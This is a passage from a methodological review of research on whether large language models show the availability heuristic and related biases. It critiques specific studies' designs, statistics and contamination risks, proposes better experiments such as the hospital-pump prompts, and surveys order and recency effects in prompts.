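*A Warning for AI Biases at Work* does not print its availability question, but part of the design can be worked out from its conversation counts. At 1,000 conversations per group, its 40,000 conversations make 40 groups. Each condition needed four groups, because the researchers ran it on two models, with and without the debiasing instruction, so the six experiments had ten conditions in total. Four of the biases, including anchoring and framing, normally need two conditions each to detect, which leaves two conditions for the other two experiments. Availability therefore probably had just one. If so, the 93.2% comes from a single question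 with no control version.

The question may have been the letter task, the best-known test of availability, but this is a guess. If it was, GPT-4 could have failed for an unrelated reason. It processes text as tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside them, so it may have trouble telling which letter comes third in "ask". It could then get the answer wrong even if no word was easier to retrieve than another. Until someone publishes the question, nobody can tell whether GPT-4 made an availability error or some other kind.

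The public question used by Pantana and colleagues has several problems. They chose "yes" and "no" because they took the words to be about equally frequent, but in their own counts "no" was about 13 times as frequent as "yes" in the English collections, 20 times in the Spanish ones and less than twice in the Italian ones. The counts also mix different uses of "no". Spanish speakers use it where English speakers say "not", and in English it appears in phrases such as "no money". A person who answers "yes" may be thinking only of replies to questions, where the two words could well be about equally frequent. The researchers also did not measure whether "yes" comes to mind more easily than "no", the step that Sedlmeier and colleagues found missing from the original letter study.

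A model that favoured "no", or favoured the second option, would also score 100% without any knowledge of word frequency, because "no" was the right answer in every run and came second in the question. The researchers could have checked for this by asking which word is rarer in half the runs, so that a model that always answered "no" would be wrong half the time. GPT-3.5's results suggest that it may have had such a preference, because they depended heavily on the language of the question. It answered "no" in none of the 11 English runs, one of the 27 Italian runs and 11 of the 18 Spanish runs. The true gap in frequency between the words is wide in both English and Spanish, so it can't explain that pattern.

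A deeper flaw is that the task can't detect the error that reporting bias would cause in a language model. A word's frequency in the training text is close to its frequency in text generally, so a model that judged how common everything is by how often it appeared in training would get this question right but still overestimate how often planes crash.

### The bus-stop problem

Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that matter to business managers. For availability, they used another problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper and asked the models how many different patterns of stops are possible if a bus stops at exactly r of the ten stations on its route.

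The answer is the number of ways to choose r things from ten:

10! / [r! × (10 − r)!]

This gives 45 patterns for two stops, 252 for five, and 45 again for eight, because choosing eight stations to stop at is the same as choosing two to skip. But people's median estimates fell steadily as the number of stops rose, even though the true number first rises and then falls. The usual explanation is that patterns with two stops are easier to imagine than patterns with eight, so more of them come to mind.

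Chen and colleagues asked the question with r set to 2, 5 and 8. They also wrote two business versions with the same answers, one about choosing r of ten suppliers and one about a truck that stops at r of ten distribution centres. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered every version 30 times at each value of r, for 540 answers in all. Both models' median answers were correct in every condition. GPT-4's odds of an error were about an eighth of GPT-3.5's. The odds of an error were about twice as high for five stops as for two, probably because the calculation is longer. They did not differ significantly between two stops and eight, whereas people do much worse with eight than with two.

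*AI Thinks Like Us*, a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, reported that ChatGPT mirrored human biases in half of the tests. Availability was not among the biases it mirrored, which is easy to miss from the headline.

But the good result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the problem has an exact formula and a model that can apply it doesn't need to imagine any bus routes. People did badly because they estimated, and there is no sign that GPT-4 had to. The comparison between two and eight stops is more informative for GPT-3.5, which did make mistakes, but the researchers compared how often it erred, not whether its wrong answers were too high or too low. Availability predicts estimates that are too low for eight stops, and equal error rates would not rule that out.

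### One question asked a thousand times

Asking a model the same question 1,000 times gives a very precise measure of how it answers that question. If the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error around 93.2% is only about 1.6 percentage points. The result is not an equally precise measure of availability effects in general, because the model may answer another question about the same heuristic completely differently.

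Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, provide unusually clear evidence of this. They asked language models 16 questions from the psychology of judgement and choice, 100 times each. Three of the questions tested the same bias, ignoring a sample's size when judging how reliable it is. The table shows how often each of their four main models gave the rational answer.

| Model | First question | Second question | Third question |
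|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88% | 0% | 100% |

A researcher who used only the third question would have concluded that GPT-4 always ignores sample size and Llama 3 never does, and one who used only the second would have concluded the opposite. The two GPT-4 results on availability differ by the same amount, and they come from two questions that have much less in common than these three.

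The table also shows that the answers varied little from run to run. Bini and colleagues asked these four models ten questions about beliefs. In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and question, all 100 answers fell into the same category (rational, human-like or neither).

Statisticians have a standard correction for answers that come in clusters. If a study collects N answers in total, with n answers to each question, the number of independent answers it is worth is

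N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question. It is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if the model always gives the same answer to a given question. Suppose ρ is 0.9. Then 1,000 answers to one question are worth 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent answers. The same 1,000 answers spread over 100 questions, with ten runs each, are worth 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 110. The cost is identical, and the second design has about 100 times as much information about how the model handles questions of that kind.

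The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, since nobody can estimate ρ from a study with a single question. But the near-identical answers in the 40,000-trial study, and in the one by Pantana and colleagues, suggest that ρ was high. The comparison with people is also weaker, because the 56 people each had their own memory and history of hearing "yes" and "no", while the 56 runs of GPT-4 all came from one model.

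### Questions the models may have met in training

A famous test question may be in a model's training text, along with the right answer and an explanation of why people get it wrong. Because of this overlap, called contamination, a model may answer correctly because it has learned that particular answer. The letter question has been in psychology textbooks for decades, and the Linda problem, which tests representativeness, is even better known. It describes Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong concern for social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

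Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) found in early tests for *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* that ChatGPT consistently got the Linda problem wrong. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT got it right. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the model further on human feedback, but they could not confirm it. They then wrote a new question with the same logic, about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who is reading in a café. It asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT had apparently learned the answer to the Linda problem but not the rule behind it, since it chose the artist who likes to read in 18 of 20 runs. Of 20 people, 10 made the same choice.

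Rewording is the usual defence. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) used it in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, though not for availability. They tested puzzles like the one in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People tend to answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 150 variants of three such puzzles, along with 50 trick questions. In one variant, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together and the food processor costs $40 more, so the cooker costs $80. A late version of GPT-3 answered $160, as people would if they simply subtracted $40 from $200.

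That version of GPT-3 got 10.5% of the 200 tasks right, ChatGPT 79.5% and GPT-4 97%. The later models can't have memorized the answers to these particular puzzles, but they could have learned the general solution from discussions of the bat and the ball, because rewording a question doesn't change its structure. This may not matter for arithmetic puzzles, where learning the method is the point. It matters more for availability, where a model could learn from textbooks only that the obvious answer is wrong. Such a model would do well on every reworded version of the letter task without knowing how often letters appear.

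A better test would include consonants that are more common in first position, for which the obvious answer is correct, along with K and R. A model that had merely learned to avoid answering "first position" would get those consonants wrong.

The bus-stop study contains a small test of contamination, although the researchers did not present it as one. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were recalling the answer to the 1973 problem, they should have done best on the original wording, but they made fewer mistakes on the reworded problems about suppliers and trucks. Recall of the original therefore probably did not help much. However, the supplier version is more plainly a question about combinations, which may have made it easier.

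Contamination can also push a model towards the wrong answer, because textbooks describe the typical human error alongside the correct solution. In the 40,000-trial study, GPT-4 got the Linda problem wrong in 98.7% of trials, although the problem and its solution must have appeared many times in its training text. The researchers had told it to act as a research participant, and most participants get this problem wrong, so a good imitation would include the mistake. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 because it imitated participants better, and its 93.2% on availability could have the same cause.

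The evidence for the imitation theory is mixed. Bini and colleagues found that models answered less rationally when told to behave like an ordinary retail investor, and more rationally when told to act as a rational investor. These shifts are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are far too small to account for a rate of 93.2%. Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the Linda problem without any role and still found a high rate of conjunction errors. Bini and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 answered a conjunction question from the same 1983 paper correctly in all 100 runs. Their prompt also asked for a confidence level and a short explanation, which may have helped, and they may have used a later version of the model. A result that varies this much on one of the most famous questions in psychology is a poor basis for calling a model biased or unbiased. Asking the same availability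 questions with and without the role would be an easy way to test the imitation theory for availability.

### Newer models

Later studies test newer models, but mostly on other biases. Bini and colleagues, who published their results in January 2026, tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. These were a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). On the ten questions about beliefs, the large recent models did best. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. On six questions about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble, larger and newer models instead gave more human-like, less rational answers.

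Availability concerns beliefs, so the improvement on beliefs is the relevant trend. However, none of the ten questions tests availability. They cover sample size, base rates, conjunctions, the gambler's fallacy, confirmation bias, anchoring and overconfidence. A careful reader can answer most of them from the question alone, as with the bus-stop problem, so it is reasonable to infer that newer models do better than GPT-3.5 on availability problems of that sort. The inference is much weaker for judgements such as how often people die in tornadoes, which depend on what a model absorbed in training and can't be worked out from the question.

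The anchoring question is the closest of the ten to such a judgement, because the model has to estimate a percentage that the question does not give. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer every time, Claude 3 Opus gave it in 43% of runs, and Llama 3 70B never did. One question is again too few to support a general claim, but the results were more mixed than for conjunctions or the gambler's fallacy, where all four models gave the rational answer in every run.

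Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, tested a much more recent model. They used data from 553 Americans who had estimated, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win certain states and combinations of states. For each person, they gave GPT-5 a description with the same age, sex, education and home state, and asked it the same 78 questions. To make the task more like the human one, they let the model see only its seven most recent questions and answers. They also told GPT-5 to answer as if nobody yet knew the result.

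GPT-5's probability judgements were far more coherent than the people's. People gave two events happening together a higher probability than at least one of the events alone in 58.5% of their judgements, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. More than a third of these human errors were double errors, in which the combination got a higher probability than each event alone, but almost none of GPT-5's were. When people gave separate probabilities that Trump and Biden would win the same state, the sum differed from 100% by an average of 25 percentage points, while GPT-5's probabilities added up to almost exactly 100%.

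Imannezhad and colleagues distinguish coherence from accuracy, and availability is a problem of accuracy. Suppose the reference probability of a terrorist attack in a certain city this year is 2%, and a model estimates 12%. It also assigns 88% to no attack and 3% to an attack and a transport strike in the same year. These estimates satisfy every rule in the study, yet the estimated risk of an attack is six times the reference value. The GPT-5 result is therefore not evidence against availability distortions, but it does help with measuring them. If a model's probabilities are coherent, a gap between its estimates for dramatic and dull events is less likely to be noise.

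The newest published tests explicitly labelled as availability tests are in *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), which covers eight biases and 45 models, including GPT-4.1, o4, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0. For availability, it uses 30 scenarios, each with blanks (a job, a tool, a number) filled in to make 25 variants. Every variant is written at five levels of detail, giving 3,750 prompts for each model. The paper illustrates the bias with someone planning a trip who remembers a friend's story about a turbulent flight that ended in an emergency landing, and asks whether flying or driving is safer. "Driving" counts as the biased answer.

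Small, recent models scored fairly well. Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, avoided the biased answer in 95.0% of availability prompts, compared with 78.2% for its predecessor, Phi-3.5-mini. Adding detail to the prompt reduced biased answers on availability by up to 14.9%. At the highest level of detail, the researchers added true background information about the scenario, much as a retrieval system would.

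This design avoids the worst fault of the earlier studies by using 30 scenarios instead of one. However, the variants of each scenario are near copies, so the test is closer to having 30 questions than 3,750. The scoring is also generous, because a model's score is the share of answers that are not biased, and even an irrelevant answer counts in its favour. The models replied in free text, so a program had to find each answer by matching words and checking whether the language around them was positive or negative. This method may misread a reply that sympathises with the fear of flying before recommending the plane.

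The most serious gap is the lack of a control prompt. A model that answers "driving" after the story about the flight might have given the same answer without the story. Suri and colleagues' own availability question has the same problem. It describes a phone that is cheaper than the alternative and rated slightly higher by experts, but the boss's brother had one that broke within a week. The researchers report that this anecdote swayed both ChatGPT and the 40 people in the study, but they describe only one version of the question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) does compare answers with and without a recent example in the prompt. Flying versus driving is also the stock textbook illustration of the availability heuristic, so the correct answer may come from memory.

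Nobody seems to have published the letter, bus-stop or famous-names experiment on a model released in 2026. The famous-names task would be the most useful to repeat, because it is the human result that has held up best and, unlike the letter task, it doesn't depend on spelling. Unlike the original listeners, a model still has the list in its prompt when it answers and can count the names, so researchers would ask for an immediate answer with no written reasoning. They would use many lists, with the famous names sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and add control lists with the same numbers of men and women but no famous names. If the model misjudged the control lists just as often, the problem would be poor counting, whereas errors mainly on lists where the smaller group was the famous one would mean that fame was the cause.

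## A vivid or recent case described in the prompt

People who ask a chatbot for advice often describe something that has just happened and ask how likely it is to happen again. A woman writes that burglars broke into her neighbour's house last night and asks whether hers is next. A manager whose courier lost a parcel on Monday asks whether to switch couriers. One burglary hardly changes a city's burglary rate, but the description of it is part of the text from which the model generates its answer.

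An experimenter can study the effect of a vivid case by adding or removing it and leaving the rest of the prompt alone, without knowing anything about the training text. Suri and colleagues used a simpler test in 2023, asking ChatGPT about the phone that broke within a week. They told it to imagine it was an agent that could do anything, and asked for a one-sentence answer because it otherwise tended to avoid the question. The result is now mainly of historical interest. The model was GPT-3.5, and they asked it for a choice, not a probability that could be compared with a reference value. The story also came from the boss's brother, which gives an adviser a reason not to recommend that phone whatever its failure rate.

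### A paired test with one added example

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a more careful design, with a control. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich wrote a pair of prompt templates for each of 30 biases. In the availability pair, both prompts describe the same business situation and ask for the probability of a particular outcome. The treatment prompt also mentions one example of that outcome that happened recently. The model chooses one of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

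Each model answered the two prompts in separate calls, so it could not see its first answer when giving the second. It could reason freely before choosing, and another call to the same model then extracted the option it chose. In a random half of the tests, the options appeared in reverse order, because models sometimes favour an option for its position.

The situations came from 200 management scenarios, each with an industry, a job and a decision. In one, a clinical operations manager at a drug company decides whether to go ahead with final-stage trials. GPT-4o filled in the details of each scenario five times, which gave 1,000 pairs per bias. Using varied scenarios is much better than asking one question a thousand times. The researchers checked ten pairs for each bias by hand and found faults in three of the 300 pairs.

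If C is the control answer and T is the treatment answer, the availability score for one pair is

score = (T − C) / max(T, C)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model gave a higher probability after reading the recent example. The table shows each model's average score over the 1,000 pairs.

| Developer | Average availability score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 0.13; GPT-4o mini 0.16; GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.16 |
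| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku 0.26 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.04; Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.10; Gemma 2 27B 0.11; Gemma 2 9B 0.09 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B 0.14; Llama 3.1 70B 0.25; Llama 3.1 8B 0.11; Llama 3.2 3B 0.02; Llama 3.2 1B 0.07 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 0.12; Mistral Small 0.21 |
| Microsoft | WizardLM-2 8x22B −0.10; WizardLM-2 7B 0.11; Phi-3.5 0.02 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B 0.15 |
| 01.AI | Yi-Large 0.13 |

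Nineteen of the 20 models scored above zero, and the average was 0.11. That puts availability in the middle of the 30 biases. Information bias, the habit of asking for information that can't change the decision, was the strongest at 0.54. A program that picked options at random scored −0.05 on availability, so scores such as 0.02 or 0.04 are too small to be much evidence of bias. All 20 models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

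The score is hard to convert back into percentage points because it divides the change by the larger answer. A rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.50, but a rise from 80% to 90% scores 0.11. GPT-4o's 0.13 could mean that its answer rose from 70% to 80% in every pair, or that it rose from 10% to 20% in a quarter of the pairs and didn't change in the rest. The difference matters to someone who relies on the model's advice about rare events.

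### How far one case should move an estimate

The scoring treats every rise in an estimate as bias, but a recent example is also information, and a careful reasoner should sometimes raise an estimate after hearing it. The right size of the increase depends on how much the reasoner already knew.

Suppose a factory has tested a part 1,000 times and seen 20 failures, a rate of 2.0%. If the next test fails, the record becomes 21 failures in 1,001 tests, or about 2.1%, so that one case should make almost no difference to the estimated failure rate.

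Now suppose that the part is new and has passed all five of its tests. The observed failure rate is zero, but no sensible engineer would conclude that the part can't fail. A common way to handle this is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before testing begins. Bayes' rule then gives this estimate after f failures in n tests:

(f + 1) / (n + 2)

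With no failures in five tests, the estimate for the new part is 1/7, or about 14%. If the part fails the sixth test, the estimate becomes 2/8, or 25%. One failure therefore raises the estimate by almost 11 percentage points for the new part, but by only a tenth of a point for the old one.

Both results follow from one rule. If the estimate is p, and the evidence behind it is worth N tests, one more failure should raise it by

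(1 − p) / (N + 1)

N is 1,000 for the old part and 7 for the new one, where the uniform prior counts as two tests on top of the five real ones.

On the scale of the paired test, the correct update scores about 0.05 for the old part and 0.43 for the new one. No model in the table averaged as high as 0.43. A reasoner who started from the uniform prior and had seen five failures in 20 tests would correctly raise the estimate from 27% to 30%, a score of 0.10, very close to the models' average. That average therefore fits sound reasoning from a modest record as well as it fits a mild availability bias. Many business questions involve modest records, since a manager may have dealt with a supplier only a few dozen times.

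The differences between models are more informative, because every model answered the same pairs. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.26 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.04. Unless the two had very different background knowledge about the questions, at least one of them gave the recent example the wrong weight, but the test can't show which. A model that ignored every recent example would get a perfect score on availability, but giving the example too little weight is also a fault. The same benchmark includes a test for conservatism, the tendency to revise a belief too little after new evidence.

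The eleven-point scale is also too coarse for rare events, where people worry most about overestimation. The correct change from 2.0% to 2.1% doesn't show up, because 0% is the nearest option to both. A model whose estimate rose from 4% to 6% would have to choose 0% and then 10%, and would get the maximum score of 1.

### What a fair test has to specify

The factory calculation relied on the extra test being new and on the engineers picking the part before anyone knew whether it would fail. Users, by contrast, choose their cases after they know the outcome. They mention a burglary because it happened, and rarely mention neighbours who were not burgled.

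This selection changes how much a case should shift an estimate. Suppose a town's burglary rate is either 1% or 2% of homes a year, with both equally likely, so the best estimate is 1.5%. A researcher picks one home at random and finds that it was burgled this year. That is twice as likely if the rate is 2%, so the probability of the higher rate rises from a half to two thirds, and the estimate rises to 1.67%.

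Suppose instead that a user who knows 200 households in the town reports that at least one of them has been burgled. If the rate is 1%, there is an 87% chance that the user could report this. If the rate is 2%, the chance is 98%. The report is almost as likely at either rate, so it should raise the estimate only to 1.53%.

A recent case can also deserve far more weight than the long record implies, because something may have changed. Suppose parts normally fail 2% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that the latest batch is faulty and half its parts will fail. Before any testing, the probability that a part from this batch will fail is about 2.5%. If the first part tested fails, the probability that the batch is faulty rises to about 20%, and the probability that the next part will fail rises to about 12%. The same reasoning applies to the woman with the burgled neighbour if thieves tend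 to return to a street where they have succeeded.

A fair test of whether a recent case distorts a model's estimate must state or control the size of the existing record, whether that record already includes the new case, how the case came to the user's attention, and whether the underlying rate can have changed. In the cleanest version, the new case should not change the estimate. For example, the prompt could say that a hospital group used 1,000 identical pumps for a year, that 20 failed, that the failure rate was steady throughout, and that an identical pump is about to go into service. The treatment prompt would add that one of those 20 failures happened last Tuesday. The estimated probability that the new pump fails within a year should be 2.0% with either prompt, and a reliably higher estimate from the treatment prompt would be a distortion.

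Two extra prompts would make the result easier to interpret. One would mention last Tuesday's delivery of hospital linen, to check whether even an irrelevant sentence changes the answer. The other would mention a pump that ran for a year without trouble. If that case lowered the estimate as much as the failure raised it, the model would be giving too much weight to single cases of either kind. If only the failure had an effect, the excess weight would be specific to failures. Each added sentence should go in the same place in the prompt, since position can also affect the answer.

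This design has the same weakness as the bus-stop problem. A model can get the right answer by dividing 20 by 1,000, without weighing the case at all, and current models would probably do so. Experimenters can avoid this by asking about risks with a large public record and leaving the figures out of the prompt. The model then has to produce the rate from what it learned in training, as it does for a real user, and the experimenter still knows the right answer. For example, if a user describes a burglary and asks for the yearly burglary rate across England, that one burglary should have practically no effect on the estimate.

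### The same test in the middle of a conversation

Real users often mention the incident before they ask the question. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) studied the effect of such earlier messages in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They used the Munich prompt pairs for nine biases, including availability, with up to 300 scenarios per bias. Eight models, all released in 2024, answered every pair in three settings: with the prompts alone, as in the original study; after a neutral user message; and after a user message that showed one of the nine biases. In the last two settings, the model replied to the user's message before it received the question.

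The neutral message makes it possible to separate the effect of a biased message from the effect of any message. A neutral message increased the average size of the bias scores in seven of the eight models, by between 0.019 and 0.086, and reduced it by 0.101 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Scores from single prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves as an adviser in a longer exchange.

Biased messages had a smaller effect, mostly in the opposite direction. In six of the eight models, scores were lower after a biased message than after a neutral one, though the difference was statistically significant in only five. Availability bias and the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow the majority, fell most. The models also did not pick up the particular bias in the user's message. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average change was −0.020 when the message showed the same bias as the test and −0.026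 when it showed a different one. This gap could easily be due to chance, and the other seven models showed no such pattern either.

The score can't show whether the model reasons more from a striking incident when the woman with the burgled neighbour does so, because the control and treatment answers both come after the same biased message. Suppose that, without a message from the user, adding a recent example to the prompt raises a model's estimate from 20% to 30%, which scores 0.33. After an alarming message from the user, the same addition raises it from 40% to 50%, which scores 0.20. Weerasekara and colleagues would record a fall in availability bias, although the alarming message had doubled the control estimate.

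Their averages also ignore the sign of each score, so a model that moved up in one pair and down by the same amount in the next would look strongly biased. In the original benchmark, the program that answered at random had an average size of 0.54 across all the biases, while the 20 real models ranged from 0.30 to 0.40. The average size may therefore rise or fall because the answers are more or less erratic.

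The biased messages may also be unusually obvious. A model wrote them on request, and three other models rejected any that did not clearly show the intended bias. The researchers suspect that obvious signs of biased reasoning prompt models to correct for it. If so, a user who mentions an incident in passing could influence a model more than one who argues from it openly.

The released prompts would allow a more direct test of how far the user's story moves the model's estimate. Someone could ask the model only the control question, once alone, once after a neutral message and once after a message that reasons from a memorable incident, and compare the three probabilities. The comparison would still need a reference value, for the same reasons as before.

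### Stories set against a well-known record

Knipper and colleagues, who studied 2.8 million responses from 45 models, asked the models whether to fly or drive after a friend's emergency landing. The question meets one condition for a fair test, because commercial flights have such a long safety record that one frightening landing should not affect the choice. But the study had no control prompts, so it can report only the share of unbiased answers, not how much the story changed the answers.

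Those shares were high for the larger models. OpenAI's o4-mini avoided the biased answer 98.2% of the time, GPT-4.1 96.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 88.6%. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the share rose with size, from 49.3% for the version with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to 79.9% with 7 billion, 92.9% with 14 billion and 98.0% with 72 billion. The smallest models may have been guessing, since picking at random between two answers would give about 50%.

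More detailed prompts reduced availability bias, with most of the improvement coming from the first added level of detail. Averaged over all the models, 72.2% of answers were free of availability bias with the least detailed prompts, 82.1% when the prompt gave basic context and restated the question, and about 87% at the three higher levels of detail. Some of the more detailed prompts also asked the model to be objective or accurate, so part of the improvement may have come from that instruction. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, had no detectable effect on availability bias.

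Eight models with the same names appear in this study and the Munich one. If the two tests measured the same weakness, the models with the highest shares of unbiased answers in this study should have had the lowest Munich scores.

| Model | Score in the paired test (higher = larger rise after the recent example) | Unbiased availability answers in the 45-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.25 | 93.6% |
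| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.15 | 98.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 85.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.10 | 89.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.09 | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.07 | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 77.3% |

Instead, the models that gave the most unbiased answers about flying and similar topics were also the ones whose estimates rose most after a recent example (rank correlation 0.85). The exact figure means little because there were only eight models, four of them from one company. But the pattern makes sense if the two studies measured different abilities. A larger model has learned that flying is safer than driving, and can use this fact when a user tells a frightening story. It also makes more use of the rest of the prompt, including a recent business failure that may well be relevant, while a very small model often does neither.

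If this explanation is right, a high score in the paired test may partly reflect attention to evidence, and a high share in the 45-model study may partly reflect knowledge of famous facts. A single ranking of models by "availability bias" would then depend mostly on which test the researchers chose.

In one sample exchange, a user who had recently heard about a plane crash asked whether to take a flight. Gemma 2 9B recommended flying, called such stories anecdotal and pointed to the very low chance of a fatal crash. This is a good answer, but a harder test would use an obscure risk, such as a gas leak in a holiday flat, where the model has a rough idea of the rate but no textbook lesson to draw on.

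### Emotional wording with the facts held fixed

To separate the effect of fear from the effects of recency and concrete detail, an experiment would have to present the same facts in calmer and more upsetting words. None of the studies above did this, and no published experiment seems to have done it for language models' probability estimates. The paired test comes closest, but its treatment prompt adds a new case, which changes the facts as well as the tone.

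Asking models how concerned people should be about health and safety risks would not show whether a vivid description distorts their probability judgements, because concern properly depends on an outcome's severity as well as its probability. A model that rates a 1% chance of paralysis as more worrying than a 1% chance of a rash has made no mistake, and a rise in its stated concern after an upsetting description could come entirely from the severity. The experimenter would have to ask for the probability and the concern separately.

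The hospital pumps would work for this. Every version of the prompt would state that 20 of 1,000 pumps failed and then describe one of those failures in one of four ways.

| | Neutral wording | Upsetting wording |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | One of the 20 failures happened last Tuesday, and the patient died. | One of the 20 failures happened last Tuesday, and the patient died in terror. |
| Detailed | One of the 20 failures happened last Tuesday. The pump on Ward 6 stopped at 2.10 a.m., and the patient died at 2.40. | One of the 20 failures happened last Tuesday. The pump on Ward 6 stopped at 2.10 a.m., and the patient begged for help until he died at 2.40. |

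The record already includes the failure, and nothing in the four descriptions bears on how often pumps fail, so the reference value is 2.0% throughout. Comparing the columns would show the effect of emotional charge, and comparing the rows would show the effect of detail. All four descriptions mention a death and a date, which keeps severity and recency the same. Researchers could use the same four kinds of description with questions that leave out the figures, such as the yearly risk of a house fire in a named country, so that a model could not calculate the answer by division.

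Emotion can also come from the user, who may write "I'm terrified of flying" without describing any incident. The experimenter has to choose the risk carefully, because fear is sometimes evidence. Someone terrified about a lump may have noticed something alarming and left it out of the message, and a doctor would be right to take that into account. A passenger's fear is not evidence about the crash rate of airliners, so a model that gives a frightened passenger a higher crash probability than a calm one has made an error.

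Running these prompts on an open model before and after post-training would show whether post-training taught it to raise its probability estimate when the person only needed a kinder tone.

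## Extra weight on the latest item in a list, an archive or a number series

The position of a sentence in the prompt can by itself change a model's answer, so the hospital-pump experiment kept each added sentence in the same place. Giving extra weight to the newest date or the last number in a series could also distort answers. Distortions are easiest to test for in number series, because a researcher who generates the series knows exactly how much weight the last number should get.

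### The last item in the prompt

The early evidence comes from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which people usually taught a task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four snippets of film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and asked it to label another. Reordering one set of four examples raised accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. When three positive examples came first and one negative example came last, the model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, although half of the test reviews were positive.

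The same thing happened with questions of fact. After four solved questions, GPT-3 repeated the first and second answers about 8 percentage points more often than was correct, the third 14.3 points more often and the fourth 16.1. GPT-3 also favoured words that are common in text. When it sorted articles into 14 categories of equal size, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This resembles the effect of reporting bias, except that it changes the choice of a word rather than an estimate of risk.

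Zhao and colleagues found a simple correction for this bias. They kept the examples in the prompt but replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A", for which a neutral model would give each label 50%. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. Dividing each label's probability by its value for the meaningless input removes this bias, which lowers a 70% positive score to about 59%. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. These findings concern token probabilities, not stated estimates of how likely an event is.

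Later work suggests that parts of some models still favour the last example, but that other parts cancel the effect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of small open models, found that shuffling twelve examples left the average result unchanged. The components that look up the examples still favoured late ones, enough to multiply the odds of an answer by 1.6 to 2.3 when its example moved from the first position to the last. Another 24 components cancelled this preference, and when the researchers switched them off, the model favoured whichever label came last.

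Adding examples to a prompt doesn't always make their order matter less. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) measured how much accuracy varied across five random orders of the same examples. As the number of examples increased, the variation shrank on classification tasks but grew on reasoning tasks.

Forecasters and advisers rarely give a model labelled examples. They are more likely to give it conflicting documents, and the first one often has more influence. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six models on 920 biomedical questions, each with one document that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first, and reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several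 news articles were closest to the first article.

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, measured how the order of documents affects the answers of Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google. Each prompt held two short documents that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and Fitch rotated the order and the answers to cancel out any bias towards a particular word. The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the test. Moving an answer from second place to first multiplied its odds by about 1.4 in one version and about 5.9 in another, although the two versions differed only in wording. A measure of position bias from a single prompt template is therefore of little use.

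Other studies found a recency effect. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), prompts contained one claim from the user and one from a document, and the models relied more on whichever claim came immediately before the question.

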